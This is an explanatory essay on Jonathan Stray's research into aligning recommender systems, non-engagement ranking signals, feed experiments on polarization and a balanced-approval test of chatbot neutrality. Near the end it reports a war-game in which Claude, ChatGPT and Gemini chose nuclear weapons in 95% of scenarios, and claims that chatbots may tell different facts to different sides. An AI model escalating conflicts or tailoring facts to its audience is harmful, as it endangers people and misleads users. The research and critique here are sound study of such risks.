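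Stray linked recommenders to alignment research most directly in a paper that had two versions. He, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the first at a machine-learning workshop in 2020. The second, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), added Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, whose employer had kept their names off earlier versions. It lists Stray and Adler at the Partnership, and Hadfield-Menell at UC Berkeley and CHAI. Since Hadfield-Menell was also an author in 2020, Stray was probably working with a CHAI researcher about a year before he joined the centre. CHAI was also one of the Partnership's academic partners.

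Stray and colleagues began with how companies had already dealt with clickbait. Early recommenders favoured whatever people clicked on, which rewarded misleading headlines. Yahoo and Facebook responded by measuring how long people stayed on a page after clicking. These simple measures missed a lot, so most large systems came to use a classifier, a model that learns to recognize clickbait from examples people have labelled.

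The paper's name for this practice is "values engineering". Designers identify a concept such as clickbait or healthy conversation, collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them. Then they adjust the recommender so users see more or less of what the classifier detects. They can add the concept to the objective during training, launch only updates that improve it, or move individual items up and down the ranking.

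Some concepts suit this treatment better than others. Spotify used a simple definition of fairness, counting a playlist as fair if its artists had different levels of popularity. A classifier for toxic comments helped *The New York Times* decide which comments its staff should review, but such models can misread language in ways biased by race and gender. Misinformation is harder still, because checking a video may require someone to find and speak to a witness.

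The authors accepted that values engineering had worked for a variety of problems, but objected that companies used it on one problem at a time, often after the harm was widespread, and that each fix took months or years. A fix could also cause a new problem. For example, a company that optimizes for time spent instead of clicks gets less clickbait but perhaps more addiction. Designers also choose which problems to work on, and they tend to notice the ones that affect them and people they know.

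The paper proposes four directions for research. One is to develop useful measures of alignment, with standard tests for each kind of recommender. Another is to involve the people affected in design and operation. The paper's example is a food-donation service for which volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. For every donation, the service used each model to rank the possible deliveries, then combined the rankings by the Borda voting method, which gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. The service's designers reported a fairer distribution of food, and the participants considered the system fair. But those participants belonged to a single charity, and nobody had shown how to do the same with a billion users.

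The third direction is interactive value learning, in which the system keeps learning what users want instead of relying on a fixed set of labels. The proposed method is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell had developed with Stuart Russell and others. It treats the objective a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it. The last direction is to give more weight to considered judgement than to immediate reactions. A service might show users a summary of their past month, let them think about it and ask whether they are happy with how they spent the time.

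The paper proposes four remedies but contains no experiments of its own. None of the four had yet worked on a large commercial platform, so the paper's description of current practice has held up better than its confidence in any of them could.

### Controls, surveys and competing feeds

In September 2020, the Partnership brought together 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others to discuss what recommenders should aim for. Stray summarized the discussion in *Beyond Engagement*. Participants who ran recommenders said that only 1% or 2% of their users ever adjusted a control. Even if ten times as many did, at least 80% would still get the default settings, so the defaults have to be designed for something better than engagement.

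In 2012, Stray liked Pariser's idea of a slider that would let readers choose how much disagreement to see. His emphasis had changed by the time of the journal article, in which he called user control essential but insufficient, partly because choices that are good for each person can still add up to a bad result for everyone.

Platforms can survey users about almost anything, but people don't visit Facebook to answer surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Stray recommended paying a panel of users to answer questions regularly, so that a system could learn how their views changed as their feeds changed. He also recommended scoring whole feeds instead of single items. A recommender that ranks items one by one may fill all ten places in a feed with stories about Donald Trump, which can make a poor feed even if each story is worth reading.

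Stray also wanted outside organizations to offer their own feeds, so that someone who trusts the BBC could use the BBC's ranking on another platform. This idea goes back to the 2012 column on filter bubbles, where Stray hoped for "a thriving marketplace" of filters.

### Is alignment a matter of picking metrics?

The title of the April 2020 post suggests that a company can align an AI system by choosing the right number to maximize. This leaves out the difficulty of getting a powerful system to pursue any goal as intended, so someone who read only the title could think that alignment is fairly easy.

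In a more careful post on the Partnership on AI blog, Stray calls the alignment of general AI "a major unsolved problem" and predicts that optimizing only for survey answers would fail. Stray also compares optimizing for well-being to social engineering, with all the problems of large AI systems and of public policy, but argues that large-scale optimization is already happening and that leaving it unmeasured is unlikely to be better. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for putting a well-being metric into the objective function, where the pressure to game it is greatest, and the Facebook case illustrates the difference.

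There is also doubt about how much harm recommenders do. In an earlier post arguing for recommender alignment, Vendrov and Nixon had linked recommenders to addiction, damaged relationships and radicalization. In October 2021 they added a note accepting that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument didn't depend on that evidence, because they expected work on recommenders to help with the alignment of general AI.

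Stray had grown more cautious about cause and effect since the 2012 columns. The reading list in *Beyond Engagement* includes a study that found polarization in the United States growing fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. It also includes an experiment in which following news outlets from the other political side for a month reduced polarization slightly. The journal article, however, cites an experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased it. A recommender that simply maximized the variety of opinions could therefore increase polarization, so Stray wanted companies to measure polarization itself.

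### Stray's reasons for the move

Stray's website lists the jobs without explaining the change of field. Stray came closest to explaining it in a later podcast, In Reality's *In Democracy, You Can't Avoid Conflicts*, when the host asked how a background in media had shaped their path. Stray answered that people experience very little of the world directly, so most of what they know comes through media, and that machines now decide much of what reaches them. Stray connected the two subjects in this answer but did not say what prompted the move.

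During the fellowship, The New Modality asked Stray for their biggest dream of a better world. Stray said they were "deeply disturbed by increasing polarization" in the United States and elsewhere. They thought it would help if everyone understood how conflicts work, with each side believing the other is acting in bad faith and both having been badly hurt.

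## What has Stray done at Berkeley, and how has the subject shifted?

Stray joined CHAI as a visiting scholar in June 2021, employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that hires staff and handles administration for university groups studying threats to humanity's survival. According to CHAI, Stray came to study how the algorithms that select social media posts affect well-being, and especially how to design recommenders for better news and information. By 2024, interviewers were introducing Stray as a senior scientist, but it is unclear exactly when the title changed.

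Stray's early work at Berkeley continued his work at the Partnership on AI. Since then, his focus has shifted from how recommender systems affect their users to how AI affects people in conflict with each other.

### Choosing values

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) tried to set out what recommenders could aim for instead of engagement. Its 21 authors included employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, and academics in law, psychology and computer science. The paper covers values as well as harms because a news recommender that excludes false stories still has to choose which true ones to show. It defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition taken from value-sensitive design, a field that studies how to build technology around people's values.

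To make their list, the authors merged four existing compilations, including one from a large BBC study of its users. They added virtues from several ethical traditions and known problems such as polarization. The Partnership on AI then asked about 40 people from its member organizations to pick a type of recommender and rate how much each value mattered for it. For each value on the final list, the authors suggested ways to measure it and design changes that might promote it. As a detailed example, they worked through how to increase the political diversity of the stories in a news recommender.

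Many of the values conflict. Suppose a recommender can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research suggests that dieting videos would make it worse. Stray and his coauthors ask whether the system should then refuse to show the videos this person wants, but they don't answer. More user control isn't a simple solution either. They cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. The paper gives designers a list of values but no rule for choosing among them, and it lists who should settle such conflicts, and how, as an open problem.

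In a March 2022 essay, Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani argued that watching people's choices cannot show what they want or what is best for them, according to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022). If that is right, predicting clicks more accurately won't fix a recommender, because even a perfect prediction that someone will watch a dieting video doesn't establish whether they should see it.

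### What the platforms already knew

Companies had run many experiments on these questions but published few of them. CHAI and two other groups helped arrange a day-long workshop for 18 people representing seven large platforms, three universities and one institute. The participants debated 20 propositions about non-engagement signals, which are any information used in ranking other than engagement, such as a quality score or a survey answer. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported the conclusions, along with what public evidence they could find, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Stray was one of the ten authors.

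Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram switched some users to a mostly chronological feed, and over three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. But engagement isn't the best signal over longer periods, as YouTube found with tabloid videos. Facebook once removed some of its quality measures, such as its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active.

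Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items, and several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with people staying longer. But the predictions are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers, and a company can exploit this. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way makes users appear to support a decision the company has already made.

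Cunningham and colleagues also found an answer to Stray's old complaint that nobody knew what Facebook's 2018 change had done for its users. The company had surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. This was typical, since changes in ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) Narrower goals, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers, are easier to achieve.

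The paper recommended more item surveys and better measures of quality. Its evidence has two weaknesses. Much of it relies on what unnamed platforms reported, and success is usually measured by whether people keep coming back, which matters to the company but doesn't show that users are better off. Some companies have still taken an interest. Pinterest published a "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals" to encourage others, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* credits UC Berkeley with helping to develop such guidance.

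Stray also co-wrote *Better Feeds* with 15 others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, published the report in March 2025 for policymakers and product designers. *Better Feeds* urged them to make the design of algorithms transparent, give users meaningful choices and protective default settings, and require publicly audited assessments of long-term effects. In a later commentary, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the institute found that most platforms don't run comparison groups for longer than a business quarter. A test that short would have missed the reversal at Facebook.

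### Turning to conflict

Stray published a paper in 2022 on designing recommenders to reduce polarization, and co-wrote another in 2023 on how platforms' algorithms affect polarization and violence. In the interview with In Reality, Stray said that as a conflict researcher they had begun to worry that they would drift into theory unless they followed at least one real conflict closely. They chose the American culture war, and now write a newsletter about it called *Better Conflict Bulletin*.

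One issue covered the January 2025 aircraft collision over the Potomac River, which President Trump had linked to diversity hiring at the Federal Aviation Administration. Stray told the podcast that nobody yet knew the cause, and that anyone who blamed diversity hiring or ruled it out was posturing. But the accusation had some history behind it. In 2014 the agency had begun screening would-be air traffic controllers with a questionnaire that gave top marks to people who said science was their worst subject at school. Congress later banned the questionnaire. Because the agency had kept its aptitude test, Stray thought it had probably not let through anyone truly unqualified. Stray advises readers to follow sources that make them angry, because those sources know things the readers don't.

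Stray takes a related idea from peacebuilders, who help hostile groups to live together before and after wars. Peacebuilders prefer "multipartiality", which means being on everybody's side, to impartiality, which means being on nobody's, and Stray thinks journalists should too. Stray and an assistant had gone through three years of three publications that journalists read, and found that mentions of objectivity were critical by about three to one. But Stray says 70% to 80% of audiences still ask for impartial or balanced news.

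### Six months of rearranged feeds

Stray's largest study so far tested whether a different feed could make Americans less hostile to the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report an experiment on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 presidential election. They recruited desktop users of Facebook, X or Reddit and asked them to install a browser extension. When a participant opened one of these sites, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The server took the same half second for everyone, including a control group whose feeds it didn't change, so that differences in delay couldn't distort the comparison.

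The team itself chose two of the five alternative feeds and picked the other three through a competition among researchers. The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. The team measured it with a 100-point "feeling thermometer" and questions about being friends with people from the other party.

| Feed | What it did | Effect on polarization |
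|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
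| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five feeds, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the thermometer shrank by 1.5 points because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so this would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The team found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even though Add News was designed to improve that knowledge.

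The result is only just statistically significant, and the team had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result passing the usual 5% threshold would have been about 40%. In the result's favour, all five estimates point in the same direction, although they share a control group and so aren't five separate confirmations. Piccardi and colleagues also found a similar fall, of 2.1 points, in an earlier experiment that changed people's feeds on X for ten days. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, but the team found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

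The paper's subtitle promises less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which was true on only one of the three platforms. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. These changes are small, but the rise on X shows that a company's existing feed isn't always the best one, even for its own business. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the new posts may have pushed out ones people valued.

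Other experiments have found no effect on polarization. Researchers working with Meta around the 2020 election tested chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, and feeds with less from politically like-minded sources. Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues reply that such studies mostly tested options the platforms already had, and that many other algorithms remain untried. They also expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its feed for everyone, because their extension couldn't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and gave politicians and publishers no reason to post differently. The case of BuzzFeed and Facebook makes it plausible that publishers would respond to such a change, but an experiment on individual users can't measure that response, so the larger effect is still a prediction.

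A review of other attempts to reduce polarization found an average shift of 5.4 points, more than three times as large. Most of those attempts were single sessions with doubtful lasting effects, whereas a platform can apply an algorithm to all its users and leave it running. The authors therefore call their own effect sustainable, though no one has tested it for longer than six months.

Research on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds, has been more encouraging about users' experience. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds around the same election. The engagement-based feed amplified moral and emotional posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), and Northwestern IPR reports that a redesigned feed reduced toxic content and was more enjoyable. Stray is moving in the same direction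 through GreenEarth, a project building open-source feed algorithms with the well-being of users and communities in mind, as Prosocial Design Network (2025) announced.

### Can a chatbot be neutral?

People increasingly get political information from chatbots, and experiments have found that talking to one can change political attitudes even when nobody intended it to persuade. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a chatbot's answers are neutral. They start from the idea, taken from mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides.

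For an answer *y* to a question *x*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval it gets from each side, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Suppose three answers score (0.90, 0.30), (0.70, 0.68) and (0.50, 0.50). The third has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides approve of the second more. The second is the neutral answer because its gap is 0.02, compared with 0.60 for the first. The frontier requirement rules out the easy way to be even-handed, which is to refuse to answer and displease both sides equally.

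The team took 200 questions on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five were the normal responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote the other three, of which two argued for opposite sides and one gave each side a short paragraph. 7,434 Americans each rated four answers.

On every issue, at least one answer had high approval from both sides. The two-paragraph answers were most often neutral, and the average gap in approval between the sides was below 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the reader's own side, so a company might not lose many users by offering them. The normal answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more on average, though the lean varied by issue. Approval was lower when the question was angry or loaded, which is when a neutral answer is most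 useful.

Approval is a limited measure because two sides can both approve of a wrong answer. The team avoided this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing, but real arguments usually mix the two. The study also measured only what people thought of an answer, so it can't show whether reading balanced answers makes anyone less hostile. Stray and colleagues want some widely used AIs, though not all AIs, to be neutral, because they fear that each side will otherwise have its own trusted source.

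### Conflict as a catastrophic risk

As of late 2026, Stray describes AI that worsens human conflict as "a catastrophic AI risk", and warns that "we will end up destroying each other" if machines encourage people's worst impulses. Stray regards conflict as a basic part of democracy and wants to make it constructive rather than prevent all of it. A profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, gives the same reason for studying search engines, social media and chatbots.

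A chatbot could do exactly what each of two enemies asks and leave both more eager to fight. This differs from the usual worry about alignment, that an AI system will pursue the wrong goal. The danger is plausible, but Stray's own experiment provides only weak evidence that it is catastrophic. Some political scientists doubt that dislike of the other party leads to support for violence, as the 2026 paper on feeds acknowledges. In that experiment, dislike fell a little, but support for violence didn't measurably change. Even if the link is real, the drop in dislike may have been too small to produce a measurable change in support for violence.

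Stray's website makes three claims about current AI models without naming the studies behind them. The most striking is that they "escalate to nuclear war 95% of the time in simulations". The figure matches the result of a war-gaming experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, which Common Dreams described in *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026). Payne set Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini against one another in simulated armed conflicts, and they decided to use nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios. Stray's wording goes further, because a country can use a nuclear weapon without starting a full nuclear war. Payne's models also played each other, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens when a human leader asks one for advice.

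Another claim is that AI models make people more certain they are right, and the third is that the models tell different facts to different sides. Stray was more cautious about the third claim in April 2026. The Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Can Make Conflict Worse or Better* (2026), a summary of a Stanford talk, says that chatbots may worsen conflict "especially if they give different answers to people on different sides". The neutrality study tested how people rated the answers, not whether a chatbot changes its facts to suit the person asking, so it doesn't settle the matter.
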